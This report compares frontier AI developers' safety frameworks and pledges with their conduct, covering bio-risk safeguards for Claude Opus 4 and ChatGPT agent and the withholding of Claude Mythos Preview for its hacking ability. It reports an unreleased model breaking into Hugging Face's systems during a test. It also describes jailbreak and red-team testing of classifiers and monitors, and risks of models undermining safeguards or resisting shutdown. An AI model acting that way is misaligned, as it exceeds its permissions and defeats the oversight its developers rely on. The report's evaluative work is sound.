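# Safety risks that frontier AI developers call new, and how their promises before release compare with what they did

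## What developers call a new risk, and how a pledge is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones, and each has published a safety framework, a set of rules about the dangers it expects from its own products. A safety framework links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft. METR, a research organization that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework of some kind. The frameworks consist largely of pledges, which are a developer's public statements that it will or will not do something under stated conditions.

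### The steps a pledge can attach to

A model goes through several steps before the public can use it. In pre-training, the first and largest step, the model learns from a large body of data, mostly by predicting how a text continues. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then tries tasks and earns a reward for success. Alongside training, the developer measures what the model can do and attacks its own safeguards, usually inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from outside systems. Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model. Release, which OpenAI calls external deployment, makes it available to customers or the public.

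OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sorts these steps into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies on sandboxes and monitoring. Later it relies more on alignment, the degree to which the model acts as its developers intend. Monitoring depends on monitorability, which is how reliably an observer can detect unsafe behavior from a model's written reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing down the plan.

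A developer cannot easily undo a model's release. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how outsiders can train a second model on a released model's answers, copying its skills without its safeguards. But a model can also do harm before release. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

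Promises have since come to cover earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that a developer should produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments, and OpenAI describes matching their rigor as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems at all, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said it decided this independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI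 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays the news site TechCrunch.

Unlike a pledge about release, a pledge about pre-training has to rely on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. OpenAI's proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. Pledges about earlier steps depend more on numbers like these.

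### What makes a risk "new"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "new" risks specifically enough that readers can dispute the definition. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), described how the company would track and guard against catastrophic risks. OpenAI replaced it with version 2 on April 15, 2025. In August 2026 the company announced another rewrite, saying that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, but it still used version 2's thresholds to classify its next model.

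Under version 2, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: one can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm amounts to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
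4. Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools and resources (those of 2021, for example) do not allow the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Most of the argument depends on the fourth criterion, which a familiar kind of harm can meet. In 2021, a well-equipped state laboratory could make a biological weapon, but a person with a basic technical background generally could not. If a model enables such a person to make one, the outcome is net new because the actor is different, even though the weapon is old. The same reasoning applies to an attack that one person can now afford, or one that used to hit a single company and can now hit thousands.

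The 2021 baseline also matters because it predates ChatGPT and its successors. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, every release might look like a small step, and a large increase in danger could build up without ever counting as new. Comparing each model with tools from 2021 measures the total increase. Google DeepMind's framework does something similar. METR quotes a threshold from it for weapons assistance that uses a world without generative AI as the baseline.

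OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a capability is dangerous, but the baseline for deciding how much protection that capability needs can change. When its safety advisers judge whether safeguards suffice, they also consider the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor.

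OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each capability it tracks, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches either one. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help toward making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention.

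The two thresholds also differ in timing. At High, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against the severe harm before deployment. At Critical, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it ever plans to release the model. Version 2 does not specify what safeguards would be good enough for Critical, and in all three areas that OpenAI tracks, it requires the company to halt further development until it has written that standard. OpenAI stated in April 2025 that it had no model at Critical. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced the first, Astra, which OpenAI placed at that threshold because of its hacking ability.

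### The risks that developers now name

OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. The last is the risk that AI speeds up AI research until new capabilities and dangers arrive faster than people can find and limit them.

The framework sets no separate High or Critical level for a fourth risk, models that act without authorization. OpenAI lists several versions of this risk, in which a model carries out a long series of harmful actions with no human directing it, undermines safeguards, or copies itself and resists shutdown. It places them all in its Research Categories, which are for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet the five criteria. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI suggests requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment once the model has reached High or Critical in something else, such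 as hacking. OpenAI said in 2025 that it chose this classification because its accounts of how autonomy would lead to harm were not mature enough. The Hugging Face breach fifteen months later caused far less harm than what OpenAI calls severe, so it does not by itself prove the classification wrong, but it makes the lack of a threshold harder to defend.

Other developers name much the same dangers. In METR's comparison, Anthropic's framework before its February 2026 rewrite covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomous AI research, and cyber operations. Google DeepMind's covered the same three areas, plus misalignment and harmful manipulation.

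### Persuasion, a risk that OpenAI took off the list

OpenAI's list also used to include that last item, harmful manipulation. The 2023 version tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking, with a Critical level for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to action. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moves the subject to the company's rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

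OpenAI says that many of the problems need solutions from society at large, and that persuasion risks do not fit the framework's criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. The second reason is plausible, since a risk must meet all five criteria. A covert campaign that shifts an election may do enormous damage, but the damage is not a count of deaths or a sum of money, it builds up over months, and people can sometimes correct it. This does not explain why OpenAI did not make persuasion a Research Category, which it created for risks that fail the criteria but still deserve study.

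The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing for roughly this reason. He agrees that persuasion calls for a response from society, but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He also put the question to o3, an OpenAI model, and its answer was to bring persuasion back at least as a research category. That answer isn't much evidence, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

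OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This framework covers harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. It also sets a far lower threshold for harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) nonetheless described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore uses two definitions of serious harm, and the dollar threshold in one is hundreds of times higher than in the other.

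The governance framework covers manipulation but does not make persuasion a condition of release again. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattack and weapons but none for manipulation, where OpenAI says only that its approach remains exploratory and that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing before it. A month later, in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues published a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that measured strong persuasive effects. Their work weakens any claim that researchers cannot measure the capability, but it does not affect OpenAI's main argument, which concerns the severity of the harm. Whether persuasion counts as a new risk depends more on the developer's own definition than on the evidence about persuasion.

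### The four parts of a pledge

A pledge about a dangerous capability has four parts: a trigger, a required safeguard, a step that cannot be taken until the safeguard is in place, and someone who judges. OpenAI's rule for biological and chemical capability at the High level has all four.

| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's rule for biology and chemistry at High |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What sets off the duty | The model can give a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, toward creating a known biological or chemical threat |
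| Safeguard owed | What the developer must have in place | Protection against misuse that meets OpenAI's High standard |
| Step | What the developer may not do first | External deployment |
| Judge | Who finds that the trigger has fired and the safeguard suffices | An internal advisory group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision |

Each part can be firm or soft, and a pledge is only as firm as its softest part.

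Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves judgment from an early stage. OpenAI first runs automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached the threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can accept them, ask for a deeper study with outside experts or laboratory work, or weigh the evidence as a whole. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The company has also acted before it was sure. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and the company paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, but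 it leaves outsiders with two possible dates for when a duty began, the day of suspicion and the day of confirmation.

The safeguard requirement is the least precise part of this rule. OpenAI requires protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it accepts three kinds of argument that a safeguard does this: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, monitors catch misuse before the harm grows too large, or only trustworthy people have access. The framework's appendix gives examples for each, such as training a model to refuse, blocking accounts and verifying identities, and describes ways to test them. But OpenAI calls the examples illustrative, and it sets no figure for how often a safeguard may fail. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the text clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially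 for risks from misaligned models. It also objected that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism about assurance is fair as far as the wording goes. A developer could still make the requirement more concrete by publishing what it tested and found for each model, and OpenAI does promise to publish information about its safeguards for any model beyond High.

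The step that triggers a pledge is easier to pin down, but restricting access to trusted users can itself serve as a safeguard. A developer may therefore release a model to a small group and treat the limits on that group as the protection it promised, in which case the safeguard starts at the same time as the release. The step also varies with the risk. For hacking ability rated High, OpenAI pledges safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Outsiders can see a public release, but they won't know about internal use unless the company reports it.

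The people who judge whether OpenAI keeps its promise all belong to the company. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can make decisions without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Employees can report suspected violations. OpenAI commits to outside testing only when it judges that a deployment warrants it and such testing is available.

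Outside scrutiny increased somewhat in November 2026, when OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organizations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compared the plan with chief executive Sam Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Better access would help assessors establish facts, but OpenAI would still decide whether to release a model, because assessors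 can report what they find but cannot stop a release.

### Five findings

A comparison of a pledge with what the developer later did can end in one of five findings.

A pledge is *kept* if public evidence shows that the promised safeguard was in place before the developer took the step. It is *broken* if the trigger condition had been met, the pledge was still in force, and the developer took the step without the safeguard. For example, OpenAI would break the rule in the table if it rated a model High for biology and released it with no protection against misuse.

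*Changed before it fell due* applies when the developer rewrote, weakened or withdrew the pledge before it would have had to act on it. OpenAI calls its framework a living document, and the leaders who must obey its rules also approve changes to them. The label applies even if the change was open and well argued, because the original promise was no longer in force when it would have fallen due. It does not cover use of the escape clause about competitors, which was part of the pledge from the start, so a developer that met the clause's conditions would have kept its word.

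*Disputed* means that informed people disagree about whether the trigger had fired or what the wording required, and the public evidence does not settle it. *Cannot be checked* means that the decisive evidence stays inside the company, the pledge is worded so loosely that no conduct could break it, or its trigger has not yet fired.

None of the five is a measure of how safe a model is. A safeguard that meets a pledge can still fail a week after release, and breaking a pledge does not always cause harm.

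## Help with biological weapons: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, with stricter safeguards than it had applied to any earlier one. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Both companies worried that their model might help a novice make a known biological weapon, but neither claimed to have shown that it could.

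### Two thresholds and two precautions

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 (ASL-3) has one standard against misuse and another against theft, and Anthropic requires both once a model reaches the policy's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold when it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons".

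OpenAI defines its High threshold as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices, by which it means people with basic technical training in a relevant field, make a biological or chemical threat that is already known. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses those available in 2023. Both thresholds depend heavily on the words "significantly" and "meaningful", which neither company quantifies.

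After releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next top model, Opus 4, whether or not tests showed a need for them, partly because it expected the first version of those protections to need fixing. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but it had not established that it did, and it kept open the option of returning to its older safeguards. It did rule out a need for ASL-4, the next level, whose definition is the subject of a separate dispute.

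The word "precaution" slightly understates what the policy required. Anthropic explained at the time that the higher level applies when a model reaches a threshold, or when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 seems to fit the second condition. If so, Anthropic did what it had promised, and could do so on time because it had started early.

OpenAI gave its reasons for the classification in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the report published with the model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any single one looking important. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that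 works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a "significant step". OpenAI later treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way.

### What the tests measured

Refusals can mask what a model is capable of, so developers often test a version that doesn't refuse. Anthropic did this in a trial of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they already had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at the six other developers it compared.

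Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 also covers virology questions, sessions in which experts probed the model, and tests of whether it could evade the screening of DNA orders. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that testers saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts" of the route to a weapon, but also that the model made "critical errors" that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational biology tasks, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7.

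OpenAI relied more on sets of questions with scores from human experts for comparison.

| Question set | What it measures | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Accurate information about each of five stages in creating a threat | Above 20% at every stage |
| Virology troubleshooting (350 questions) | Working out why a laboratory procedure failed | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40% |
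| Protocol troubleshooting (108 questions) | Finding errors planted in published procedures | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that people rarely write down | Above the 63% of a strong expert, below the 80% that experts reached by consensus |

These scores differ little between the agent and o3, OpenAI's earlier model, as the blog ailabwatch noted in *ChatGPT Agent*. The difference was clearer in work that draws on many sources. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, chose ten questions that require searching the scientific literature and that o3 usually gets wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

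Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with an unrestricted version of the agent. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, who have less experience than the people the experts thought would benefit most, although the experts also worried about a resourceful, persistent novice.

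None of these tests had anyone do laboratory work. Soon after the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests capture an amateur's real chance of making a weapon. A person can still make mistakes in the lab after a model has explained the procedure correctly.

### Refusals and classifiers

Both companies train their models to refuse. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to reject every request for help with a weapon, and to give only general answers about dual-use biology, which serves medicine as well as weapons. It then tested this training without the other safeguards, using difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. ChatGPT agent answered safely 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI did not treat as High. On risky prompts resembling ordinary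 traffic, ChatGPT agent answered safely 96.9% of the time.

Anthropic's models already refused such requests before ASL-3, but users could get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are ways of writing prompts that make a model disregard its training. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. When it wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use one.

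To make this harder, Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that read the user's messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous help. It trained them on artificial examples of forbidden requests, clearly harmless requests, and allowed requests that come close to forbidden ones. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

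Anthropic's main evidence from human attackers comes from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed 50 hours on average. But the challenge tested earlier classifiers. Anthropic warns that the ones protecting Opus 4 may be less robust, because they are smaller and meant to interrupt fewer harmless conversations. Anthropic also argues that jailbreaks usually make answers worse. In its figures, jailbroken answers were less detailed than an unrestricted model's on seven of the eight questions. However, the attackers moved on as soon as they reached a passing score, which probably explains much of the gap.

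Automated tests of the nearly final system gave better results. It blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples that Anthropic made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. On a set of successful attacks from earlier testing, it blocked 98.3%, up from 93.1% for the previous system. These results show that Anthropic had dealt with the attacks it knew about, but they are weaker evidence about new ones.

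Anthropic estimated that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It considered this tolerable because it believed a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that it could often repair a weakness within ten days. But a patient attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak worked. Anthropic also concedes that a person might get a useful plan quickly and carry it out later without the model. It thinks this second case is less likely, but claims less assurance against it.

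OpenAI screens all of ChatGPT agent's traffic in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether an answer is safe to show. In testing, the first stage caught 96% of the biology-related material. The second caught about 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard set. About a third of what it flagged was harmless, which OpenAI accepts to miss less dangerous material.

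Outside testers also attacked the agent before launch:

- Sixteen experts with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds. OpenAI had given it information that an ordinary attacker would not have. The company patched all seven, but when it published the card it had yet to send the institute the updated system for further testing.
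- FAR.AI, a safety research organization, spent 40 hours and found three weaknesses that defeated some layers of protection but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models. The system leaned heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, though, which could become a single point of failure.

OpenAI also tested the protected product with novices. Contractors with technical backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes about two known biological threats. On one quiz the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it, and on the other it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a small one remains possible.

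### Accounts, vetted users and theft

Someone who needs weeks of help has to keep asking, which gives the developer time to notice. OpenAI scans conversations for signs of a weapons project and has people review suspicious accounts. It bans offenders and, in extreme cases, may tell the police. It tested this process on two days of traffic from attackers it had hired. The process flagged every active attacker for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This was a fairly easy test, since people paid to attack a system are easier to spot than someone trying to avoid attention.

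Anthropic checks conversations after they end with more powerful classifiers that are too slow to use in real time. It also pays outside firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and offers up to $26,000 to anyone who reports a universal jailbreak.

Legitimate biologists sometimes need answers that the classifiers would block. Anthropic exempts some organizations after checking their legitimacy, security and past compliance. OpenAI was still building its program for trusted users when it launched ChatGPT agent. Until the program was ready, everyone got the restricted version, so the delay made the product less useful to researchers without making it less safe.

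None of this helps if someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, because a thief can run the model without the safeguards. Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, these limits would give the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, at the low end of the standard's expected range of 5–10%. The standard covers criminals, terrorists and basic insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

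OpenAI gave less detail. It listed monitoring, access controls, hardened infrastructure and limits on outgoing data, but did not state that these met its High security standard, which its framework requires for such a model. The blog ailabwatch made this point in *ChatGPT Agent*, and added that the standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

### A trial in a physical laboratory

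Better evidence about novices came after both releases. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The models included Claude Opus 4 and o3, with their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not how well the safeguards worked.

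The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

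Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a modest hindrance or a substantial help. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure, even when they didn't finish it.

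The trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, but far fewer did in either group. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect at these completion rates. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

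The result is evidence against any claim that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. Participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before these results existed. They acted because they could not rule out the danger, and the trial can't rule it out either. Even if the estimate of 1.4 were exact, it would not settle whether that counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

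The trial also left out some of the steps needed to obtain a weapon, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, whereas Anthropic's planning trial concerned how someone would acquire a weapon. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from a graded exercise, Anthropic's virology uplift trial with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for people without a model to 0.68 for those using the strongest setup. This suggests that newer models help considerably with the knowledge involved, but how much of that help carries over to laboratory work is unknown.

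### From known weapons to novel ones

Anthropic's 2026 system cards use two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 in the same position in July, but judged that the less capable Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

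More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic was still unsure how much its models could help novices. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the June release of Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. Anthropic was firmer in its September system card for Mythos 5.1, where it judged that the model has CB-1 capabilities, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

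Anthropic explains its judgment on CB-2 in the same card. It regards rare expert talent as the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon, and it concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 cannot functionally replace that talent. This is compatible with the June warning, because a well-resourced group may already have experts, and a model can save them a lot of time without replacing them. A test based on replacement could therefore miss some of the danger. OpenAI's Critical threshold depends instead on whether a model can enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, so the two companies could classify the same model differently.

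Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users. It released the related Fable 5.1 more widely, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that these safeguards send users of Fable 5 to an older model for a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions.

### Whether the safeguards came before release

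Anthropic *kept* its pledge to protect Opus 4 against misuse before release, at least for biological weapons. The classifiers were running at launch, and the company had published its tests and their weaknesses. This verdict relies on Anthropic's reading of its own standard, which required it to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Anthropic acknowledges that stricter readings are possible. If the standard required equal protection against chemical weapons, Anthropic would not have met it.

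OpenAI also *kept* its pledge on misuse. It had refusals, monitors and account reviews in place when it released ChatGPT agent, and outside testers had attacked versions of the system beforehand. The framework requires these measures to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it was up to OpenAI's own leaders to decide whether they did.

For protection against theft, the finding for both companies is *cannot be checked*, because the decisive evidence is internal. Anthropic at least claimed to meet its standard and listed measures under each requirement, so an auditor or former employee would have specific statements to contradict. OpenAI made no such claim for ChatGPT agent.

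## A model held back for its hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, code that uses a flaw to break in. A year earlier, Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and released it. This time it decided it had to build better safeguards first, and in the meantime it gave the model only to selected organizations. Nine weeks later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of about the same ability.

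### What Anthropic promised in April

Anthropic set out its plan in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which shares its name with the program for those organizations. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

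In the announcement, Anthropic said it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". But it hoped to offer all its users "Mythos-class" models, its term for models of this ability, once it had safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, so that it could refine them on a model that posed less risk.

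Neither promise included a date or a numerical standard for the safeguards. The system card was a little more specific. Anthropic planned for public models with strong hacking ability to block requests that almost never have an innocent purpose, such as writing a computer worm. They would also block riskier dual-use work, such as developing exploits, in many or most cases.

Anthropic says in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Because the decision was voluntary, no rule set the conditions under which the company could later reverse it.

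Eleven outside organizations joined the program at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Because defenders need to do much of what attackers do, Anthropic used automated monitoring to detect misuse but did not block anything, which made its choice of customers the main safeguard.

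Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Before they started, the company spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage its internal systems, the first time it had arranged such a review before wide internal use. Anthropic's separate risk report describes heavy use of the model for coding and data generation. This is consistent with the decision to keep the model from the public, since the company feared that outsiders would misuse it.

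### What outside tests found

The UK AI Security Institute tested the model on a simulated network attack with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

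Security researchers call such a simulation a cyber range. Anthropic's system card includes results from outside testers, whom it does not name, on ranges with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. These ranges had little monitoring and no active defenders, so nobody was there to notice a strange login and disconnect a server. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack a small company network on its own if the network had weak security.

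The same testers also reported that the model could not complete a range that simulated industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so these failures don't show the most it can do. Anthropic said the model had solved both of the UK institute's ranges by May.

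Evidence from real software avoids some of these limits. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, where it rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The model therefore overstated the danger in more than a third of the cases checked, but the reviewers still confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws.

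Finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and the most striking figures on exploitation come from Anthropic's own tests. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In the version of this test described in Anthropic's system card, almost every success depended on the same two flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still outperformed its predecessors.

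### The public version in June

In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release".

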